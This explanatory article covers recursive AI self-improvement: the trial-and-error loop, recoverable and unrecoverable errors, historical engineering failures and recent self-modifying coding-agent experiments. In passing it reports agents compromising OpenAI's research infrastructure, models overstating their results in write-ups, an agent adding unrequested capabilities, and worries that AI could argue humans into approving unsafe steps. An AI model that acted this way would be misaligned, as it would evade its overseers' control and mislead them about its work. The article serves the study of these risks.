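# Slow or fast self-improvement of AI: trial and error, risk-taking and mistakes that cannot be undone

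## What self-improvement is and why it involves trial and error

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps to make the next one. For example, a program that has become slightly better at programming helps to write its replacement, which starts from a slightly higher level. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculation for most of that time. By 2026 the largest AI companies and several start-ups were working towards it.

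The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Later quotations tend to omit this condition. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), opens its introduction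 with Good's sentence but ends the quotation just before the condition.

Good's argument concerns what a sufficiently intelligent machine could do, but it doesn't explain how the machine would find out which of its designs are better. It could conceivably use mathematical proof. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Ren and colleagues regard this as the theoretical ceiling of the field. But nobody has found a way to write such proofs for changes to a large neural network, whose abilities researchers mostly discover by training it and seeing what it can do. Improving one therefore takes trial and error. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes ordinary AI research this way. Large new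 ideas arrive years apart, and in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

### Three activities with one name

People now use the phrase "self-improvement" for at least three activities, which differ in how much of the work a human being still does.

In the most common form of self-improvement, usually called AI R&D automation, human researchers use AI tools to speed up AI research. A person chooses the question, and the AI system writes the code, runs the experiment or looks for the bug. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes leading companies using their own systems this way, so that each generation of systems contributes to the next.

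An agent can also rewrite parts of itself. An agent is a language model together with what Ren and colleagues call its scaffold: the instructions it receives, its memory, the tools it can use and the ordinary program code that connects them. An agent that edits its own prompts or tools is improving the scaffold. Other methods change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by having the system produce training data or feedback for its own model. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower but more stable. Anyone who has kept the old prompt, for example, can undo a bad edit in seconds.

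A model could also design and build its successor with no people involved. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for this, and the UK government's AI Security Institute uses it in roughly the same way. The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The members soon found that they had to agree on what the term meant. If it covers processes in which humans still carry out some of the steps, recursive self-improvement already exists. If humans only obtain hardware and approve each step, they may stop understanding what they approve and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

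The broad definition at the start of this section covers all three activities. This breadth is useful for studying mistakes because a bad change can pass from one version to the next whether or not a person approved it.

Published accounts give only a partial picture of how far AI companies have automated their own research, and none of those cited here describes a model that builds its successor alone. AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, dated 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By its own measurements, OpenAI had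 also reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An OpenAI employee quoted in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) went further, saying that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with humans directing the experiments. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that by September the company credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development.

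### The loop

All three activities follow the same cycle, in which a person or a system proposes a change, tests it, accepts or rejects it, and builds the next proposal on the result. A trial is one attempted change together with the test that shows whether it helped. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the changed version. The acceptance rule determines from the test results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent.

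In a hypothetical example, a coding agent fixes software faults with tools for searching files, editing them and running tests. Its developers score it on 100 repair tasks, and it solves 60. They then let it edit its own tools, and a new version of the agent replaces the current one if it solves more tasks.

The agent first proposes a new editing tool that replaces a few chosen lines instead of rewriting the whole file. The candidate solves 68 tasks, so it becomes the incumbent. The process is recursive because the agent now uses the better editor to make its next proposals. To save space, it then proposes shortening the error messages it reads. This candidate solves 63 tasks, and the rule rejects it. Third, the agent proposes changing the tool that runs tests, letting it install missing software from the internet without asking anyone. Missing components no longer hold the agent up, the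 score rises to 74, and the rule accepts the change.

Two kinds of mistake appear in these three rounds. The first is that part of the rise from 60 to 68 may be luck. If each task had an independent 60% chance of success, a second run by the same agent would beat the first by at least eight tasks about one time in seven. A rule that keeps every change with a higher score will therefore keep some changes that do nothing or do slight harm, and discard some good ones. The third change is a different kind of mistake. It does raise the score, but the agent now installs software from strangers, and none of the 100 tasks tests whether that is safe, so repeating the test would not reveal the problem.

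Real tests have the same gap between the score and what the developers wanted. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a human-written scoring rubric and an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and scored far higher than two human researchers had, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

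The quality of the test has been a problem for self-improving programs from early on. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on Lenat's involvement, since a human user had to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules by hand. Modern systems need less help of this kind. Conitzer asked a commercial AI system, in one general prompt, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and then asked it to improve the result. The system tried and evaluated a range of changes without further guidance, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so the system had not improved itself, but an ordinary user had started the loop of trial and error with two requests.

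### Errors that leave room for correction

If the developers in the example learn a month later what the third change did, they can return to the version before it, discard or recheck whatever the agent built on top of the change, and carry on. Returning to an earlier version after a change has gone wrong is called a rollback, and an error is recoverable if a rollback or some other repair can put it right. Some programs of the 1990s had a form of rollback built in. Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm", for example, undid earlier self-modifications by backtracking.

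An error is unrecoverable when the means of correcting it, or the people who would correct it, are gone. How bad an error looks at the time is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. A change that cuts the agent's score to zero is harmless if someone has kept the old version, because everybody notices and the repair takes minutes. It is much worse if a change leaves the score untouched but slowly corrupts the stored copies of earlier versions. Recovery also depends largely on who else can act. If the agent deletes its own archive, it cannot restore an earlier version, but a company with a second copy elsewhere can.

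A rollback also restores only the software. If the agent had installed a malicious package that sent the company's passwords to a stranger, restoring the old test tool would not undo the leak. The developers could still recover by changing the passwords, but that would take more work than a rollback. The further the effects of a change spread beyond the machine it ran on, the less a stored copy helps, and in the most extreme case an error leaves nobody able to try again.

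OpenAI had to recover from an error in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the container service that ran the agents' programs during training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, stopped for two weeks on the latest models that the company meant to deploy. The recovery worked because staff discovered the problem, were able to shut the service down, and could accept the delay. All three conditions were external to the agents, and a more capable system, or a company under more pressure, could change any of them.

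An unrecoverable error can build up over many steps. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare cases of misalignment in current models, where a model pursues something its makers did not intend, compound as each model builds the next. These cases would become more frequent and less understood until people lost control. People might still be able to roll back at each step, but they might see no reason to, because no single step would have to look like a disaster.

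### What "fast" can mean

The loop raises two questions about danger. The first is how many risky trials it needs to reach a given level of ability. Careful people could examine each of a dozen trials, but over a hundred thousand, even a very small chance of disaster per trial adds up. The second is whether running the loop faster makes an unrecoverable error more or less likely.

This second question has no single answer, because a loop can be fast in three ways. It can run more trials per month, make larger changes in each trial, or spend less testing on each. Some invented figures show how far these come apart. Let a system need 200 trials to reach some level of ability. Let one proposal in twenty be harmful, and let the test miss one harmful proposal in ten. The expected number of harmful changes that get through is

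200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.

If developers run the same 200 trials in a month instead of a year, the expected number of harmful ones is still one. The risk per unit of progress is unchanged, though the risk per month is twelve times as high. The developers also have less time between trials to notice harm. If the harm takes three weeks to show, they will have run about 140 further trials by then, compared with about 12 at the slower pace, and must decide which of them to trust.

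However, if a shorter test misses three harmful proposals in ten, the expected number missed rises from one to three, regardless of the pace of self-improvement.

Larger changes are the hardest to judge. Suppose that 20 big redesigns can achieve as much as the 200 small steps, that one redesign in four is harmful, and that the test misses one harmful redesign in five. Then we would again expect one harmful change to pass the test (20 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1). Because this change replaces a large part of the system, the cause of the harm is harder to trace and its effects may be harder to contain. With other figures, the redesigns would be safer than the small steps, since fewer trials mean fewer chances to go wrong.

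In practice, one kind of speed can lead to another. Anthropic reports that as AI-written code multiplied, human review became a bottleneck. A company in that position can let the queue grow, review less, or hand the review to a machine. Anthropic now has Claude read each proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them.

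## Trial and error in human technology, and how far the comparison holds

Engineers in other industries have long missed faults in review and found many of them only when a product failed in use. Both sides of the debate over self-improving AI appeal to this history. One side expects AI to need as many failures as earlier technologies did, and so to advance slowly enough for people to correct it. The other side answers that a machine can fail a million times overnight without hurting anyone. To judge between them, it helps to know what failures contributed to the earlier technologies.

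### Blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". A person produces many ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, often only in the imagination, and keeps those that pass.

Campbell never claimed that "blind" variations had to be random, though Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits to having confused the two while defending the theory. Simonton now measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that it comes to mind at once, its usefulness, and how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand. An idea that is unlikely to come up at first (0.1), proves very useful (0.9) and had an informed hunch behind it (0.5) has a sightedness of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is nearly blind even though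 the idea was not picked at random. Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament was partly blind in this way. A filament had to meet several requirements at once, and one that looked promising would often fail on durability or another requirement.

The engineer Walter Vincenti applied Campbell's idea to aircraft design in a 1990 book. *The blind man's knowing* (McCarty, 2003) describes his comparison of the engineer to a blind man with a cane on an unfamiliar street. The man has a purpose and some intelligence, and he learns about the street by tapping his cane. Better science gives him a longer cane. With a wind tunnel, for example, designers can reject a bad wing before anyone flies it, but they still have to find out in service whether the whole aircraft is any good.

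Critics of Campbell's theory object that creative people are mostly guided by what they know. Simonton answers that these critics rarely define guidance, and that on his definition a fully guided idea would not be creative. Several studies have challenged his numerical prediction that the share of a person's attempts that succeed does not depend on how many they make. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect failures wherever people try something new, but it does not provide a failure rate that could be applied to AI.

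### Wright's law

Manufacturing has better numbers. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. In the usual notation,

c(y) = c(1) × y^(−α),

where c(y) is the cost of the y-th unit and α says how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a study of investment in technologies, calls the fall at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−α), the learning rate. A typical value is 20%, for which α is about 0.32. If the 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th then costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512. Each further cut of 20% requires as many units as the factory has made in its whole history.

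Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced, however long production takes. A factory that makes 100 units a year reaches its 800th after eight years, and one that makes 800 a year reaches it after one, but the law predicts the same cost for both at that point. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the output. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can hold at once if cumulative output grows exponentially. This makes it hard to tell which of them is at work. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative output tends to follow a smooth exponential, because adding up production over many years evens out yearly fluctuations, and the two laws then make similar forecasts.

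The difference would matter a great deal for self-improving AI. If progress depends on the number of attempts, a system that makes a year's attempts in a week also makes a year's progress. It would make much less if progress depends on elapsed time, perhaps because a field has to wait for advances elsewhere. Most of the historical curves come from industries that grew too steadily for the effect of attempts to be distinguished from the effect of time.

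*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) shows how experience could produce this kind of curve, using a model that contains only trial and error. In the simplest version, a technology has one part, whose cost starts at 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, which is kept only if it is lower. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it reaches a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. Only about five of those 99 attempts succeed. Each success halves the cost on average, but the chance of success equals the current cost, so successes become rarer as the cost falls.

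Real designs have parts that depend on each other. A forklift and a conveyor belt can both move boxes across a room, but switching from one to the other changes the costs of other steps. In the fuller model, changing one part redraws the costs of d parts, and the model keeps the change only if their total cost falls. The exponent α is then 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1 and d = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. With d = 3 it takes eight times as many, which roughly matches the typical 20% learning rate, and with d = 10 it takes about a thousand times as many. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run exponent. When a few heavily connected parts limit improvement, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

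If an AI system resembles this model, the number of parts will matter less than how tightly they depend on each other. But the model leaves out the damage a failed attempt can do and the possibility that the test is wrong.

### The Comet and the Falcon 1

The de Havilland Comet had a misleading test and deadly failures. It was the first jet airliner in commercial service and began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside, so every flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax again. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying the type, but investigators did not find the cause. Engineers made dozens of changes to address possible causes, including fire, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke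 up near Naples, killing 21 people.

The authorities then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Government engineers at Farnborough put a complete aircraft's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including roughly 1,200 the aircraft had actually flown. A crack had spread from the corner of a window, where the stress was far higher than the designers had calculated.

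Engineers had known about metal fatigue for about a century, and de Havilland had tested for it. One of its cabin sections had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But the company had already used that section for a strength test at about double the normal pressure. The overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers. Manufacturers later tested fatigue on a separate airframe, and a redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

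Engineers learned from the experiment in the tank that fatigue had caused the crashes. The crash off Elba had taught them very little, since much of the wreck was still under the sea and their repairs were guesses. They could run the experiment because other Comets still existed and did not have to keep flying.

SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, reached orbit on its fourth launch. On the first, in March 2006, a fuel leak started a fire, and the engine stopped about half a minute after lift-off. A year later the second rocket got into space, but sloshing propellant sent its upper stage out of control. The third launch, in August 2008, failed because a new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown, which pushed the lower stage into the upper one. On the ground, air pressure had hidden this thrust. The engineers lengthened the pause before separation, and the fourth rocket reached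 orbit eight weeks after the third failed.

Each of these failures had a different cause, which gave the company something specific to fix. Radio measurements from the rocket helped a good deal in finding these causes, whereas engineers had to guess why Mars Observer stopped transmitting in 1993. Nobody was hurt in the launches, and the customers could replace their satellites. Even so, Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, has said that a fourth failure would have ended the company. If it had gone bankrupt, few people would now use the Falcon 1 as an example of learning by failing. Histories of technology are more likely to include projects that survived their mistakes, which makes trial and error look safer than it was.

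### Whether intelligence can replace luck

In a 2011 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, the blogger Alexander Kruel gave a reason to doubt that a more intelligent designer would need far fewer failures. He accepted that intelligence has real advantages over biological evolution, since it can plan ahead, experiment directly and copy solutions that others have found. It can also reach designs that evolution cannot, because every intermediate form of an animal has to survive and reproduce, while an engineer can design a jet engine without first building a series of useful partial versions. But Kruel thought these advantages help mainly with problems whose outlines somebody already knows. When a discovery is new, in his view, nobody knows what to look for, so intelligence depends on luck much as evolution does.

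He compared intelligence to a searchlight. More intelligence makes the light reach further, but the next discovery may also lie further away. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery.

Some made-up figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the first discovery takes ten weeks. If every discovery makes the search 20% faster but the next one needs 30% more searching, each takes about 8% longer than the last, and the twentieth takes 46 weeks. If every discovery instead makes the search 30% faster and the next one needs 20% more searching, each takes about 8% less time than the last, and the whole series takes less than 130 weeks, no matter how many discoveries it includes. Neither Kruel nor the people who replied to him had measurements to show which case was right.

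Some commenters questioned how much luck matters. One saw much of modern innovation as engineering, in which people use known physical laws to work out what should be possible. Another accepted Kruel's premise about luck but rejected his conclusion, pointing out that evolution had produced human intelligence by trial and error without understanding anything, so a machine could use the same method and run it faster. A third partly agreed with Kruel that the returns to extra intelligence might run out early, since designing circuits and managing memory involve problems with no known efficient general solution. But shortcuts that work well enough in practice could make that limit unimportant.

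Some of Kruel's examples no longer hold. He asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented one that had, AlphaZero. It started with random moves, played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and became stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time. Kruel also expected progress to come from slow, step-by-step work on specialised expert systems, and doubted that such systems would combine into one capable agent. Developers have since trained single general models that write, program, use tools and hold conversations.

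AlphaZero counts against Kruel's prediction, but it is also a very pure case of trial and error. It improved by playing bad moves and losing tens of millions of times, and each loss took only a fraction of a second. Its success doesn't show what happens when trials are slow or when nobody can write down the rules of the game. Kruel made the related point that a mind that wants to get good at dealing with people has to wait for them to react.

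### Learning a skill by failing at it

A later online essay on the mistakes a superintelligent AI would make argues from skill and does not depend on Kruel's claim about luck. It distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things. A person can read every book about surgery and still be a poor surgeon. People become skilled by trying things slightly beyond their ability, failing, and adjusting, and what they later write in books is mostly a record of such attempts. A superintelligent AI could absorb all of these records, but none would exist for a task that nobody had tried, so it too would have to learn by failing. Greater intelligence would extend its ability to harder tasks, where mistakes can do more damage. The author fears that such an AI might kill everyone by botching an experiment in advanced physics, without wishing to harm anybody.

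Readers of the essay replied that knowledge reduces failures, since otherwise schools and libraries would be useless. Human records may also contain a great deal of unused skill. Someone with enough time could combine old results into an untried method that works the first time. The author accepted that knowledge reduces failures but denied that it eliminates them when the task is radically new.

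One reply argued that simulation could make an AI's mistakes in the real world very rare. The AI could measure how a few atoms behave, use this to simulate molecules, and go on to cells and larger things. Because all atoms of one kind follow the same rules, a few measurements could support a simulation with millions of moving parts. But the commenter said an AI could not use simulation to check whether a smarter successor is safe, because fully simulating the successor would amount to building it.

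That exception has limits. Developers can run a stronger system inside an isolated computer and watch it before giving it any real power, much as the engineers at Farnborough tested their Comet in a tank. But the system being tested might itself be dangerous, so the test is safe only if the isolation holds.

### Trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society that forbids risky trials loses the knowledge that would have made it safer. He made the argument in a letter dated 1 April 1979, a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Critics of nuclear power wanted proof of safety before anyone built more reactors. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, replied that "Without error there is no learning". First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people run them, find the faults and remove them,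 so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered. The steam engine, for example, would never have passed a test that demanded proof of safety in advance.

Three Mile Island fits this argument fairly well, because the public learned a lot from the accident with little harm to their health. According to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1% of a normal year's background radiation. The accident ruined the owner's finances and exposed faults in the plant's design, maintenance and management.

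Wildavsky used "resilience" for the ability to recover from unexpected trouble and "anticipation" for the attempt to prevent trouble beforehand. He wanted a balance between the two and set conditions for relying on resilience. Society should still guard against the most likely harms and the most dangerous ones. It should also keep several technologies in use in case one fails. Although the letter defended nuclear power against special rules, Wildavsky wrote that he would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the energy industry. The more a society trusts later generations to choose well, the more it can leave for them to correct. All of this assumes that later generations will exist and be free to choose.

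Wildavsky developed the argument in the book *Searching for Safety* (1988). Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, an approving review by the legal writer Walter Olson, describes the book's ideal as very large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown, with some coming to harm and everybody else learning from it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. The publisher's summary includes this exception, but people who quote only the slogan about trial without error leave it out.

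Morone and Woodhouse asked when learning from mistakes stops working, and found four difficulties in environmental policy. A trial may affect the whole planet at once, and its harm may be irreversible. The harm may also take decades to show, as with the pesticide DDT, for which persuasive evidence took some 25 years to accumulate. Finally, there may be too many hazards to watch, since American industry was using more than 60,000 chemicals. Yet Morone and Woodhouse found that the United States had avoided the disasters critics predicted, and they partly credited regulators who assumed the worst, limited possible damage and tested substances early. This supports Wildavsky's belief that societies can cope with new technology, though the regulators relied on anticipation more than he liked.

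### How far AI resembles these cases

AI differs most from rockets in how much is lost when an attempt fails. Each Falcon 1 launch used up a rocket, and the early Comet failures killed 56 people. A company can make a thousand copies of an AI agent, change the scaffold of each one differently, test them all in the same afternoon and delete those that do badly, paying for little more than the computing time. But a new large model can take months of training on very expensive machines, so a trial at that scale is more like a rocket launch.

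Saved versions also make failures easier to diagnose. The Comet investigators had to reconstruct an aircraft's last seconds from wreckage, whereas AI developers can restart the saved version, add one change and see whether the fault returns. This will often show them which change to remove before they understand why it caused the fault.

Fast tests help only if they resemble the real task closely enough. Simulated chess meets that condition fully because the game consists only of its rules. The water tank could compress years of flying into weeks because the engineers had guessed correctly that changes in pressure were wearing out the cabin. De Havilland's earlier fatigue test and SpaceX's engine test on the ground were also fast, but each gave false assurance because it differed from the real case in one way that nobody had thought important. When an AI system practises writing code that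 must pass a set of checks, its tests can be quick and informative, but nobody has an equally good simulator for what people will do after living with a system for five years. Human know-how has advanced unevenly for a similar reason. Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because the treatment was simple and its effect was easy to see. Teaching methods that do well in one school often work less well in the next, and it can take years to find this out.

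Human engineers had an advantage that self-improving AI may lack, because their judgement stayed the same while they changed the technology. The metal fatigue that weakened the Comet's windows did not affect the investigators' ability to find the cause. In recursive self-improvement, the system that changes may also choose the next experiments, write the tests or interpret the results. If an agent becomes slightly worse at noticing security faults, it will miss more of them in its next version, including any further change that weakens its judgement. Developers can reduce this danger by having people, or an older model that they keep unchanged, review the changes. These reviewers become less useful as the work becomes too advanced for them to follow.

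The other disadvantage is that copies share the same flaws, so the easy copying that helps with trials also means that all the copies can fail together. If a thousand machines are built to different designs, each with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, about ten will fail, and their owners can learn from those failures while the rest keep working. If the thousand machines are copies of one design with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases. The Comets shared a design too, but they had made different numbers of flights, so they did not all crack on the same day, and the airlines had older aircraft to use instead.

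A company can send a repair to every copy of a model as quickly as it sent the fault, which would be much harder with a thousand different machines. This works if the fault becomes apparent while the company still controls the copies and can find and fix it without relying on them. Wildavsky wanted to limit any technology that threatened to dominate its industry. That would apply here with some force, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect its users, the programs it has written and the reviewers that check those programs all at the same time.

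## How many trials it takes to improve an AI system

Self-improving programs usually store the versions they produce, so their failed versions are easier to count than failed designs for a light bulb or an airliner. The most detailed counts come from coding agents, for which one trial takes several hours and costs a few hundred dollars. Trials to improve a large model are slower and more expensive, and trials that involve robots or patients can be slower still.

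### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving in advance that they are beneficial. The agent's language model stays the same, so only the scaffold around it can improve.

The search starts from one simple agent with two tools. One tool runs commands. The other views and edits files, but can only replace a file as a whole. Each round then goes as follows:

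1. The program picks a parent from an archive, which holds every earlier version that still works.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children get another 140.
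5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. The program then picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak versions therefore keep a small chance of becoming parents, and the chance grows as the program explores the strong ones.

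Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, each producing one child agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Among other things, the agent had learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate search raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

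About half of the trials in the SWE-bench run failed completely. Only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code. The program discarded the other 39 because they could not make any further changes without that ability. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per attempt.

Some useful trials also looked like failures at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line of descent in round 4.

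To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it again with one part removed or changed at a time:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small test set) | Children still able to edit code, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
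| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress. Each change built on the latest working version, so one poor change made all the later ones harder.

The third row is the most informative about recursion because the original agent wrote every change. The agents got better at solving tasks, but the agent writing the changes stayed the same. This search still reached 39%, so 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench did not depend on self-improvement. Recursion added the other 11 points. It also seems to have made the trials more reliable, since a larger share of the children worked. The SWE-bench scores come from single, expensive runs, so some of these differences may be luck. On Polyglot, which is cheaper, Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation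 of 2.3 points.

It is less clear whether such gains last when the model changes. When Zhang and colleagues switched the best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which it had developed, to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19% with the same new model. But the best Polyglot agent, which had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, kept little of its advantage with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% and the original agent scored 35.6%. A developer who adopts a new model may therefore have to repeat many of the trials.

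The score also overstates how useful the agents are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recent AI agents solve SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

### Learning to make better changes

A coding agent that performs well does not necessarily produce descendants that perform well. For this reason, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues built in 2025 as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score. Suppose that one agent solves 40% of the tasks and its children solve 35%, while another solves 30% and its children solve 45%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would rate the second agent higher, unlike a search based on the agents' own scores.

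In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that proposes improvements, and the agent could not edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta agent, which changes the program. Since the meta agent can edit itself, the system can also change how it looks for improvements.

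In coding this made little difference. After 80 rounds the hyperagents solved 26.7% of the full Polyglot set, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did better on tasks the search was not designed for. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. After 100 rounds the hyperagents' median score had risen from 0 to 0.71 on the paper task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both.

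Part of the early gain came from learning the answer format, since the first agent scored 0 on the papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents. The main benefit of the hyperagents was therefore that a person did not have to adapt the search.

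According to one hyperagent's notes, version 55 of its paper reviewer was right about 63% of the papers but accepted too few of them. Version 64 was more balanced, with 61% right. After the next change, version 66 accepted 94% of the papers and was right about only 52%. The hyperagent recorded that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. It had added the memory for these notes without being asked, along with a program that tracked the scores of successive versions.

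Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this experience helped with a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They used hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots, and froze the meta agents so that they could still change the task agents but not themselves. The transferred hyperagents scored 0 at first, as did untrained ones. After 50 rounds, the best descendants of the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.63, while those of the untrained ones were still at 0.

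This is the clearest case so far of weak agents having strong descendants. All the starting agents looked equally bad on the test, but some were much better at producing improvements. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which reached 0.62 when the researchers transferred it alone, compared with 0.10 for the task agent alone.

The advantage shrank when the search went on for longer. In another experiment, where the meta agents could keep improving for 200 rounds, the untrained hyperagents reached 0.61 and the experienced ones 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience in making improvements saved many trials but did not clearly raise the final level. The experienced hyperagents had also already used 100 rounds on the earlier tasks, so they save trials overall only if they go on to several new tasks.

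People still chose the tasks, the tests, the underlying language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues do not see their results as evidence that improvement can accelerate by itself.

### AI systems as researchers

Finding a better way to train models is harder than finding a better editing tool, partly because every trial of a new method includes a training run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether current models could find a better training method. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a successful new method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that the tested models had never seen, and the researchers asked them to invent something that worked as well.

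The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They already had information about it, so their attempts were not a fair test of whether they could invent such a method.

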